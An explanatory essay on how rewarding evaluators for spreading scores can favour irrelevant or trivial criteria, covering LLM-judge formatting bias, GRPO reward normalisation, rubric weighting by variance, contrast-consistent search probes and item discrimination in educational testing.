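# When an evaluator rewarded for telling candidates apart invents differences that do not matter

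## What it means to reward an evaluator for spreading scores

An evaluator is anything that assigns scores or preferences to candidates, such as a school examination, an automatic metric, a human marker or an AI model. People usually want an evaluator to tell candidates apart. A test that gives every applicant the same mark doesn't help decide whom to admit, and a benchmark on which every AI system scores 98% no longer ranks them. Test designers, and more recently AI developers, therefore often choose evaluators that spread scores widely, or train them to do so, measuring the spread by variance or standard deviation. But scores can be widely spread for reasons that have little to do with quality.

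Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do when someone has chest pain, and the chatbot drafts four answers. All four advise immediate emergency care, mention calling an ambulance and list the warning signs. One grader correctly gives all four full marks. Another marks two of them higher because they have headings. A developer who prefers whichever grader separates the answers more will keep the second grader.

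LLM judges, which are large language models that developers prompt or train to score or compare answers, sometimes decide on such grounds. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points) and one in plain prose. The judges could answer "tie", which was the correct verdict, but four of the five mostly chose markdown. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 among those four, and was 0.10 for the fifth, GPT-4o. Headings can make a text easier to read, so Soumik also asked two human annotators to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. The study had only two annotators, and the judges are models from 2024 and 2025. Nobody had rewarded the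 judges for spreading scores, so the experiment shows that formatting can change a verdict, but not that pressure to separate answers makes it do so.

### Criteria, rubrics and importance

A criterion is one property that an evaluator checks, such as "states the correct dose". A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, usually with a weight for each. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative rubric for the chest-pain question. An answer earns 2 points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, 2 for mentioning emergency services and 1 for naming symptoms that increase the urgency, and it loses 2 for unsafe medication instructions. An LLM judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the score is the sum of the points.

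A criterion's importance is how much meeting or failing it matters for the purpose of the evaluation. A weight is somebody's estimate of that importance, and it can be wrong. Some criteria are essential, meaning that an answer that fails one is unacceptable whatever its other merits.

Discrimination means how strongly a question or criterion separates the candidates at hand. It can refer to variation alone. If a share *p* of the answers meets a yes-or-no criterion, the variance of the verdicts is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when half the answers meet the criterion and zero when all or none do. Discrimination can also refer to agreement with overall quality, so that a criterion discriminates well if better answers are more likely to meet it than worse ones. Test designers usually want agreement and have their own formulas for it.

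Neither sense is the same as importance. In the chest-pain example, all four answers mention emergency services, so that criterion has no discrimination, even though an answer that left them out could lead to a death. Half the answers have headings, so that criterion shows as much variation as a yes-or-no criterion can.

### Reliability and validity

An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same answer about the same score each time. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures this as the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects true differences between answers. The rest is measurement error. In psychological testing, a value above 0.7 is conventionally acceptable, which still allows almost 30% of the variance to be error. Rewarding an evaluator for the raw spread of its scores rewards this error as well as the true differences.

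An evaluator is valid if its scores measure what its users intend them to measure. Strictly, validity is a property of how people interpret the scores, not of the test itself, as the psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). The same test can therefore serve one purpose well and another badly.

A judge can be reliable without being valid, just as a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly consistent. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by editing scientific claims and asking LLM judges whether each claim goes further than its evidence. A verdict should change when an edit alters that property and otherwise stay the same. Reordering a claim's clauses should not change the verdict, but deleting a "may" or extending a result from one basin to all basins should. Human annotators decided the direction of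 the relevant edits. Across seven judges, with a floor of 90% on steadiness under irrelevant edits, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of those edits but changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

The judges separated texts too little on this task, so a developer would have had good reason to ask them for sharper distinctions. The same work proves that neither rate constrains the other. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would be right on all the relevant edits and wrong on all the irrelevant ones. Unless the developer also checks that verdicts hold steady under irrelevant edits, more separation could mean that the judge is more perceptive or only that it changes its verdict more readily.

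### Three kinds of difference that do not matter

When two answers get different scores and the difference does not matter, it may be noise, which disappears when the evaluator scores the answers again. It may be an irrelevant difference, which is stable but has no bearing on the purpose. Or it may be a negligible difference, which is relevant but too small to affect any sensible decision. Only noise is invented in the strict sense. In the other two cases the answers really do differ, and the evaluator's mistake is to treat the difference as if it mattered.

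An evaluator would most clearly be inventing a difference if it preferred one of two identical texts. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. On 102 test items, none of their four main combinations of judge set-up and instruction produced a preference between exact copies, though a further run with the model gpt-oss produced two. Soumik's judges also showed almost no preference between identical answers. Judges that may declare a tie seem to do so when the texts don't differ at all, but this is little evidence about their other verdicts. A judge set-up that passed Usami and colleagues' overall tests on a larger set of items still picked the right answer in only 58 of 154 cases that depended on following instructions precisely.

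How much noise one finds depends on which step one repeats. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent independently wrote three rubrics for each programming task, and a judge scored the same submissions five times with each rubric. The standard deviation was 0.020 between repeated judgments with one rubric and 0.081 between rubrics. Repeating only the scoring would have made many differences between submissions look stable when they depended on which rubric the agent happened to write. Although the rubrics disagreed about individual submissions, the three sets were almost equally good at placing correct submissions above incorrect ones (0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 on a scale where 0.5 is chance).

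An older term for irrelevant differences is Messick's "construct-irrelevant variance", which he described as excess *reliable* variance. His example was a test of subject knowledge with passages so hard to read that poor readers lose marks. Re-scoring cannot expose the problem, because poor readers lose the same marks every time. He also warned that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Headings might likewise matter in a patient leaflet but not in a reply to an emergency.

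Whether a difference is negligible depends on the decision. The difference between 71 and 72 does not matter if the pass mark is 50, but it determines who passes if the pass mark is 72. A person reading the scores can take this into account, whereas some training methods automatically act on every difference.

### Why training needs spread

The method that depends on spread most directly is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, known as rollouts, and an evaluator gives each one a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout:

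advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With the chest-pain rubric and four rollouts, the formula gives these results:

| What differs among the four rollouts | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the rubric covers; all are good | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
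| Two have headings, for which a new criterion gives 1 point | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two have headings, for which a new criterion gives 0.1 points | 5.1, 5.1, 5, 5 | 5.05 | 0.05 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two omit both the emergency evaluation and the emergency services | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

When all four rollouts get the same reward, whether they are equally good or equally bad, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this problem in 28% to 45% of training batches in mathematics experiments where each answer was either right or wrong. Rubrics with many criteria produce fewer exact ties, but some remain. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*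 (2026), 24.5% of rollout groups had no spread, and the average spread shrank during training because a fixed rubric separates answers less and less as the model learns to satisfy it.

Developers thus have a practical reason to want evaluators that give answers different scores. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's learning signal is strongest when the variance of the rewards is highest, which with right-or-wrong rewards means a success rate of one half. Ahmadi and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than four criteria, partly because short rubrics separate the rollouts poorly, and designed their rewards to vary within a group. On 500 held-out questions about the heart, their two reward functions raised accuracy from 0.362 to about 0.50, while two older ways of combining the same kind of criteria reached 0.396 and 0.412. The reward functions differed in more than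 spread, so some of the gain may have other causes. Their stated requirement was that rewards should vary whenever the answers differ *in quality*, which is narrower than asking for spread regardless of quality.

A tied group can be handled without inventing a difference between its answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. A method by He and colleagues keeps them and adds made-up reward values to the calculation of the mean and standard deviation. If all the real rollouts are correct, the made-up values lower the mean, so every real rollout gets the same positive advantage and the model can learn from the group. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points over ordinary GRPO.

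The last three rows of the table show a separate problem. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a tenth of a point for headings has the same effect as four points for emergency advice. Even sensible rubric weights make no difference within such a group.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar case in recommender systems, where the reward for a suggestion was the share of 40 people who had named the item. If only one list in a group contained an item that a single person had named, that item received the same advantage as one that all 40 had named. This is a worst case, and one of the models in the study trained well despite it.

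Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random error. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, most of the standard deviation comes from the error, and the division makes that error as large as a real difference in quality would be. Leaving the division out raised a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact. Another variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, also omits the division.

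### Spread alone, or agreement with a trusted ranking

A developer can reward an evaluator for spread alone or for agreement with a ranking that there is independent reason to trust, such as one based on expert scores or human preferences. Standard deviation measures spread but ignores order. If an evaluator that agreed with the trusted ranking reversed its own ranking and kept the gaps between scores, its reward for spread would stay the same, but a reward for agreement would fall.

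Real systems often reward spread alongside other aims. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to write rubrics and reward it for the standard deviation of the resulting scores and of the verdicts on each criterion. Both terms have a coefficient of 0.1 and are added to a main term for how fully the rubric covers what the question requires. They note that most other models trained to write rubrics learn from human or model preferences between answers.

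Agreement with a trusted ranking is the better safeguard, but it is incomplete. If the better answers in a sample happen to have headings, a criterion about headings will agree with the ranking. The ranking may also be easy to predict from appearances. In their study of edits, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on only the surface form of the answers. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in the widely used MT-Bench.

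An evaluator rewarded for spreading scores gets as much reward for a trivial difference between candidates as for a vital one, provided both spread the scores equally. When spread is measured by standard deviation, this follows from the formula. A stronger claim is that evaluators rewarded this way come to favour trivial, idiosyncratic or illusory criteria. That doesn't follow from the first claim, because the reward favours whatever varies most among the candidates, which in a mixed group of answers may well be correctness. The danger should be greatest when all the candidates are good, because the important criteria no longer vary. Testing the stronger claim requires comparing evaluators with and without the reward, and judging the importance of their criteria by some standard other than spread.

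## What an objective that maximizes spread selects

The variance of a pass-or-fail criterion depends only on the share *p* of candidates that pass. To see why, write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so that the mean is *p*. Each pass lies 1 − *p* above the mean and each fail lies *p* below it. The average squared distance from the mean is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variance of a pass/fail criterion depends only on the fraction of candidates that pass, not on how important the criterion is. It peaks at 0.25, when half of them pass. If half the answers in a group recommend a fatal dose and half have headings, the dose criterion and the headings criterion have the same variance.

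Suppose that an evaluator marks 20 answers to a question about a medicine on three criteria, and that a panel of doctors has rated the importance of each:

| Criterion | Importance | Answers that pass | Variance | Weight in proportion to variance | Weight in proportion to importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the right dose | 10 | 19 | 0.0475 | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| Advises follow-up | 5 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.3125 |
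| Uses headings | 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.0625 |

Some training methods use a form of weighting by variance. If weights are proportional to variance, an answer that is wrong only on the dose scores 0.90 and an answer that lacks only headings scores 0.45. If weights are proportional to importance, the same answers score 0.375 and 0.94, respectively.

An evaluator has to establish how good an answer is, but headings are the most informative criterion here only for identifying which of the 20 answers it is. Learning whether an answer has headings narrows the possibilities more than learning whether its dose is right, just as the best opening question in a guessing game is one that splits the possibilities in half.

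### Several criteria at once

Weights proportional to variance still leave some weight on the dose. A developer who instead chooses the weights that make the total score vary as much as possible may give the dose no weight at all.

Let *w* be the list of weights and Σ the covariance matrix, a grid with the variance of each criterion on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of criteria elsewhere. (A covariance is positive if answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the other.) The variance of the total score is *w*′Σ*w*, where *w*′ is *w* written as a row. Doubling every weight quadruples this variance, so it has no maximum unless the weights are limited, usually by requiring their squares to add up to 1. By calculus, the weights that maximize the variance satisfy Σ*w* = λ*w*, so multiplying them by the matrix only rescales them. A list of weights with this property is an eigenvector,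 and the variance it produces is λ. The greatest spread therefore comes from the eigenvector with the largest λ, called the leading eigenvector. Statisticians call the resulting score the first principal component.

If the three criteria are uncorrelated, the leading eigenvector puts all the weight on headings. Real criteria usually are correlated. Suppose that all 10 answers with headings also advise follow-up, as do 6 of the others, and that the answer with the wrong dose is one of those with headings. The covariance is then 0.10 between follow-up and headings, −0.025 between dose and headings, and −0.01 between dose and follow-up. The leading eigenvector gives weights of about −0.10 to the dose, 0.54 to follow-up and 0.84 to headings, which produce these scores:

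| Answers | Right dose | Follow-up | Headings | Score by importance | Score by variance | Score by leading eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | 0.375 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 0.625 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The weights that spread the scores most take points away for a correct dose, so the answer with the wrong dose now ranks first. These weights give the scores a variance of 0.317, nearly five times the 0.067 that importance weights of the same length would give. If the developer forbids negative weights, the spread is greatest when the dose has a weight of zero.

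The negative weight on the dose depends on which answer is the bad one. If the bad answer had neither headings nor follow-up, the dose would get a positive weight, though less than a fifth of the weight on headings.

### Noise and luck

A judge's mistakes add to the spread. If an LLM judge reverses each verdict with a probability of 10%, it will pass about 86% of the answers on the dose instead of 95%, and the variance of that criterion will rise from 0.0475 to about 0.12. The effect is larger for a vague criterion, such as "has a suitable tone", that the judge cannot assess. If all 20 answers meet it equally well but the judge passes each with a probability of 50%, the variance will be about 0.25, as much as for headings. A developer who selects criteria by raw spread would then prefer the tone criterion to the dose.

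Researchers can correct for noise if they measure it. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports a study in which four LLM judges chose between pairs of pupils' essays and named the qualities the better essay showed. The researchers estimated the spread of each quality with the noise removed, and kept only the qualities they could measure reliably. Such a correction doesn't remove a steady bias. The judges were also influenced by which essay came first, and the size and direction of this effect varied by judge. The researchers concluded that the effect was a genuine property of the judge and the data set.

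Small samples can also make a criterion's variance look too small or too large. If a model gets the dose right 95% of the time and a developer looks at eight of its answers, there is a 66% chance that all eight are right and the criterion seems to have no variance. There is also a 28% chance that exactly one is wrong, which makes the variance look more than twice as large as it is. Results also depended on the sample in *RuACT* (2026), in which researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei used rubrics to train small models on medical and scientific questions. In 21% of the cases where none of eight answers met a criterion, at least one of 64 more answers did.

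Choosing the criteria with the highest estimates makes the problem worse. Worthless criteria can score well by chance even when discrimination means agreement with quality, which should be a safer measure than variance alone. Suppose a developer knows which four of eight answers are better and looks for a criterion that those four meet and the other four fail. A criterion whose verdicts are coin tosses has a 1 in 256 chance of separating the answers perfectly. Among 300 such criteria, there is a 69% chance that at least one does, and that criterion would be right half the time on new answers. With 40 answers instead of eight, the chance for a single criterion falls to about one in a trillion.

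Any estimate of how well a criterion separates answers is partly luck, and the highest estimates tend to be the luckiest. *RuACT* checked for this by testing its selected criteria on new answers. When all eight original answers met a criterion, it had a model propose narrower "child" criteria and kept those that separated the answers. On new answers, a measure of contrast averaged 0.365 with the child criteria and 0.053 with the original criterion, so most of the separation was not luck.

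### Does it cost anything to drop a criterion that everyone meets?

A defender of spread can reply that dropping a criterion every answer meets does no harm, because it cannot change today's ranking. If all 20 answers give the right dose, the criterion adds the same amount to every score, so removing it leaves the order and the gaps unchanged. The developer also no longer needs a judge to check it.

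The reply also holds in GRPO, which compares each rollout with the others in its group. A criterion that every rollout meets adds the same constant to each reward, and as *RuACT* shows, that constant disappears when the training method subtracts the group's mean. If the rubric divides each score by the total weight of its criteria, the criterion also shrinks the gaps between scores, but it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. Raising the criterion's weight therefore makes no difference.

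Criteria that every answer meets, or that none meets, are common. In one medical training run, all eight rollouts met the criterion in 36% of nearly 123,000 checks, and none met it in another 25%. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* examines rollout groups with no spread in their total scores and reports that they almost always arose because every answer met all the criteria.

But the reply is about ranking, and people also use evaluators to decide whether any candidate is good enough. If all 20 answers give the wrong dose, the variance is again zero and dropping the criterion doesn't change the ranking, but the evaluator no longer shows that every answer is unsafe to use. Failures that all the answers share can be easy to repair. *RuACT* took 100 criteria that no rollout had met and stated each one in the prompt, and the share of answers that met them rose from 1% to 91%.

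The reply also holds only if the candidates stay the same. If the developer drops the dose criterion and a twenty-first answer arrives with headings, advice on follow-up and the wrong dose, it ties for first place. Twenty passes out of 20 are weak evidence that the model won't get the dose wrong, since a model that gets it wrong 14% of the time would produce 20 right answers in a row about one time in 20.

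Training against the score is meant to change the candidates, so a criterion that shows no variance now may still be needed to keep later rollouts from failing it. Suppose that longer answers with more headings get the dose wrong slightly more often. A dose criterion in the rubric has no effect while every rollout passes, but as soon as one gets the dose wrong, it loses reward relative to the others. Without the criterion, that rollout may earn the highest reward in its group, and training will make answers like it more common.

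This argument shows only that nothing would correct a decline if one happened, and one experiment gives some evidence against a decline. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write video scripts. When all eight scripts in a group fully met some criteria, the method replaced those criteria with new ones that targeted the remaining differences between the scripts. On a fixed test of twelve qualities, including how well scripts fulfilled the request, the best version of the method scored 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for training with unchanged criteria. Later scripts still largely met the earlier criteria.

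One of their examples suggests a reason. A criterion about covering the required story elements was replaced by one about whether the script explained its supernatural events. A script can hardly explain events that it leaves out, so the new criterion may have preserved the old requirement. A criterion about headings would not preserve a requirement about a dose in this way. Tian and colleagues also replaced only criteria that every script met. They kept those that every script failed, because uniformly low scores can mean that a requirement is still unmet.

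*RuACT* took an even more cautious approach, keeping the original criterion at half its weight and dividing the other half among the child criteria, so that the original could still penalize a later failure.

### When spread and importance coincide

Selecting for spread can give sensible results. If the pass rates in the 20-answer example were swapped, so that 10 answers gave the right dose and 19 used headings, weights proportional to variance would be 0.55 for the dose, 0.35 for follow-up and 0.10 for headings. These are close to the weights that the doctors' ratings imply, but only by coincidence.

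There is a better reason to expect agreement when the candidates differ mainly in overall quality. If strong answers meet most criteria and weak answers fail most of them, scores on the criteria rise and fall together, and the leading eigenvector roughly measures quality. This may be true of answers from people or models of very different ability, but it is less likely for eight answers by one model to one question, especially late in training.

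A developer can also account for importance by multiplying each verdict by the importance of its criterion before measuring spread. The variance then becomes importance² × *p*(1 − *p*), which is 4.75 for the dose, 4 for follow-up and 0.25 for headings. The dose now contributes 19 times as much variance as the headings do, even though dose errors are rare. The importance ratings have to come from somewhere other than the spread.

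Spread is least risky as a way of choosing among criteria that are already relevant. In *RuACT*, the model that proposed child criteria saw only the question and the original criterion, not the answers, so it had to break down a stated requirement and could not simply describe whatever happened to vary. The researchers then tested the selected criteria on 2,400 new answers, comparing the order of the rewards with the verdicts of a separate LLM judge:

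| Criteria | Pairs of answers with different rewards | Agreement with the separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching child criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled child criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The matching child criteria improved both separation and agreement. Shuffling them so that they no longer matched produced the most separation but the least agreement, even less than with no child criteria. Tied rewards count as half right, so chance agreement is 50%. The separate judge is a language model, not a panel of doctors, and even the best agreement is modest. Still, the comparison is a practical example of the formula's result that an evaluator can separate more answers while ranking them less well.

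### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier attempt to learn a separator without correct answers came from research on what language models represent as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, were concerned that models trained on human text and human ratings would reproduce human mistakes. They therefore looked for truth in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They called their method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

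For each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, they gave the model one text that answered "Yes" and one that answered "No". They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and of all the "No" texts, so that the word itself would not be the main difference. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, then assigned each text a probability of being true. Call these probabilities *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training the probe minimizes the average of a loss with two terms:

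loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one probability towards zero. Together, the terms reward the probe for giving the two texts in each pair probabilities that are as far apart as possible. Neither term uses the right answer, but Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a text other than its truth would behave so consistently under negation.

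CCS worked fairly well. Averaged over five models and ten data sets, it was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrong answers into the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall.

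Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, let *h* be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a consistency term of [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although in this example its answers show only whether the number of letters is even.

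The proof shows that such probes exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that training will find one, or that a probe as simple as those in CCS could compute the property. In one experiment to test this, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. With a model trained to follow instructions, a similarly clear effect appeared only when the prompt repeated Alice's view emphatically.

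The confidence term explains much of this. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term in turn on five data sets where CCS did well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but dropped to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. They also found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most, so CCS was selecting partly for spread rather than truth.

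Schouten and Bloem report a real case in which the leading eigenvector does not separate true statements from false ones. Their data set consisted of true and false statements about which country a city is in. They computed the principal components of the differences between paired statements, using the activations at the final full stop. The first component classified 51% of statements correctly, which is no better than guessing, and the second classified 97% correctly. When they used the activations one step earlier, at the answer itself, the first component classified 99% correctly. Truth was present in both sets of activations, but it produced the greatest spread only at the answer.

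Later methods reduced the problem but did not solve it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and rescales each group separately to remove prominent distractions before the search. But after one distraction is removed, the next most prominent feature may still be something other than truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of newer methods, including some that learn from correct answers to easier questions, and found none that was reliable. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy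 by more than 10 percentage points, while changing the tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the models represent agreement more prominently than tense, but they did not measure prominence separately.

### Adversarial imitation

Labels do not remove the problem. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a robot's, and the robot is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Skill separates the two at first, but as the robot improves, the discriminator comes to rely on irrelevant visual details. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* by adding two extra blocks to a scene in which a simulated robot arm had to lift a third. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the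 blocks started in all 100 human demonstrations, and then classified new human demonstrations as the robot's. The researchers then penalized the discriminator for telling apart the opening frames of each episode, where any difference must be irrelevant because neither the human nor the robot has yet shown any skill. With this change, the robot outperformed the human demonstrators. *SeMAIL* (2023) instead filters out distracting video backgrounds before the discriminator makes its comparison. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top ball game, the expert moved at up to 0.2 metres per second and the learner at up to 1.0, so the discriminator may have separated them by speed alone, although it had also learned that experts stay close to the ball. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a discriminator to compare a language model's answers with human ones. The discriminator trains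 only on model answers that have passed a correctness check, and its scores count only for those answers, so a wrong answer earns no reward for resembling a human one.

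## Choosing test questions by how well they separate people

Test makers chose questions by how well they separate people long before anyone trained an AI judge. They try out more questions than the test needs, calculate how well each one separates strong test takers from weak ones, and keep those that do it best. A question scores well only if people who do well on the whole test tend to get it right, so the score measures agreement with overall quality, not just variation. Educational testing is therefore a useful guide to the problems that remain with this safer way of telling candidates apart.

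### The classical measures

A simple measure compares the top and bottom of the group. In the usual version, which Tristan (1998) describes in *The Item Discrimination Index*, the test maker ranks everyone by total score, takes the top 27% and the bottom 27%, and calculates:

*D* = share of the top group with the right answer − share of the bottom group with the right answer

*D* is 1 if everyone in the top group gets the question right and nobody in the bottom group does, and negative if the bottom group does better. *Item Discrimination Indices* (Linacre, 2002) gives the psychologist Robert Ebel's rule of thumb that 0.4 and above is high and anything under 0.2 is low.

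Another common measure is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between a question (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the total score:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the average totals of the people who got the question right and wrong, *s* is the standard deviation of the totals, and *p* is the share who got it right. Test makers often leave the question out of the total because it would otherwise correlate partly with itself. The last factor is the standard deviation of any pass-or-fail score, and it lowers the correlation for very easy and very hard questions. A variant called the biserial correlation reduces this effect by assuming that people get the question right when a normally distributed skill is above a threshold.

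Suppose ten trainee nurses score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 on the rest of a test. Question A asks for the safe dose of a drug, and only the weakest trainee gets it wrong. Question B asks for the year the drug came on the market, and only the trainees who scored 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 get it right. Three is the closest group size to 27% of ten people.

| | A: safe dose | B: year |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees with the right answer | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
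| Top three with the right answer | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom three with the right answer | 2 | 0 |
| *D* | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Point-biserial correlation | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Biserial correlation | 0.89 | 0.83 |

No trainee got question A right while a stronger one got it wrong. That did happen on question B, where the trainee with a score of 4 answered correctly and those with 5 and 7 did not. Yet B scores higher on two of the three measures. Getting A wrong could kill a patient, and none of the measures accounts for that.

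Tristan shows why *D* is biased against easy questions. When more than 73% of people answer correctly, *D* can be at most (1 − *p*)/0.27. A question that 95% get right therefore cannot exceed 0.19, which Ebel would call low, even if only the weakest people get it wrong.

The biserial correlation treats such questions more fairly. According to Hambleton's *Item Response Theory* (1994), interest in it grew in the 1950s because it seemed to vary less between groups of test takers. But Linacre shows that it can exceed 1 in real data, and he prefers the point-biserial. A test maker's choice of formula can therefore determine whether a question about a safe dose looks better or worse than one about a date.

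### Slope, difficulty and information

Item response theory, which many large testing programmes now use, keeps difficulty and discrimination apart. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly:

*P*(θ) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Ability is usually measured on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the slope *a* determines how quickly the chance rises around that point. Some versions multiply *a* by a constant of about 1.7. The simpler Rasch model gives every question the same slope. A three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success, mainly to allow for guessing.

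The question's information is a measure of how much the answer narrows down a person's ability:

*I*(θ) = *a*² × *P*(θ) × (1 − *P*(θ))

A question's information peaks at *a*²/4, where ability equals difficulty, so doubling the slope *a* quadruples the peak. Because *P* is now one person's chance of success rather than a group's success rate, the most useful question depends on which people the test maker needs to tell apart.

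Suppose the dose question and the year question both have a slope of 1.5, with difficulties of −2 and 0 respectively. At an ability of −2, the dose question provides 0.56 units of information and the year question 0.10. At an ability of 0, the figures are reversed. A nursing board that wants only to keep out unsafe nurses might set its pass mark at −2, where the dose question is more than five times as informative, even though an average trainee has a 95% chance of getting it right. A university that wants to rank all the trainees would learn more from the year question.

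The model therefore gives a statistical reason to keep some easy questions. But it defines ability, θ, only as whatever best accounts for the pattern of answers. If that is partly a memory for dates, questions about dates will have steep slopes.

### Ranking people and certifying them

In 1963, the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished two purposes of testing. A norm-referenced test shows where a person stands relative to others, for example above 89% of pupils in the same year. A criterion-referenced test shows whether a person can do something, such as drive safely, regardless of how many others can.

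In 1969, James Popham and T. R. Husek argued that a norm-referenced test needs a spread of scores to rank people, but a criterion-referenced test doesn't need one. If everyone has learned the material, everyone should pass, and the lack of variance is a sign that the teaching worked. They therefore advised against dropping a question on an important skill merely because it failed to discriminate between test-takers.

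Thirty years later, Popham (1999) argued in *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* that American schools were using the first kind of test for the second kind of purpose. He was writing about the national achievement tests by which the public judged schools. These tests often had only 40 to 50 questions per subject, so their makers favoured questions that about half the pupils got right and usually dropped those that 80% or more got right. But teachers emphasize important content, and pupils tend to do well on what their teachers emphasize. Popham concluded that the better teachers teach important material, the less likely the test is to include it.

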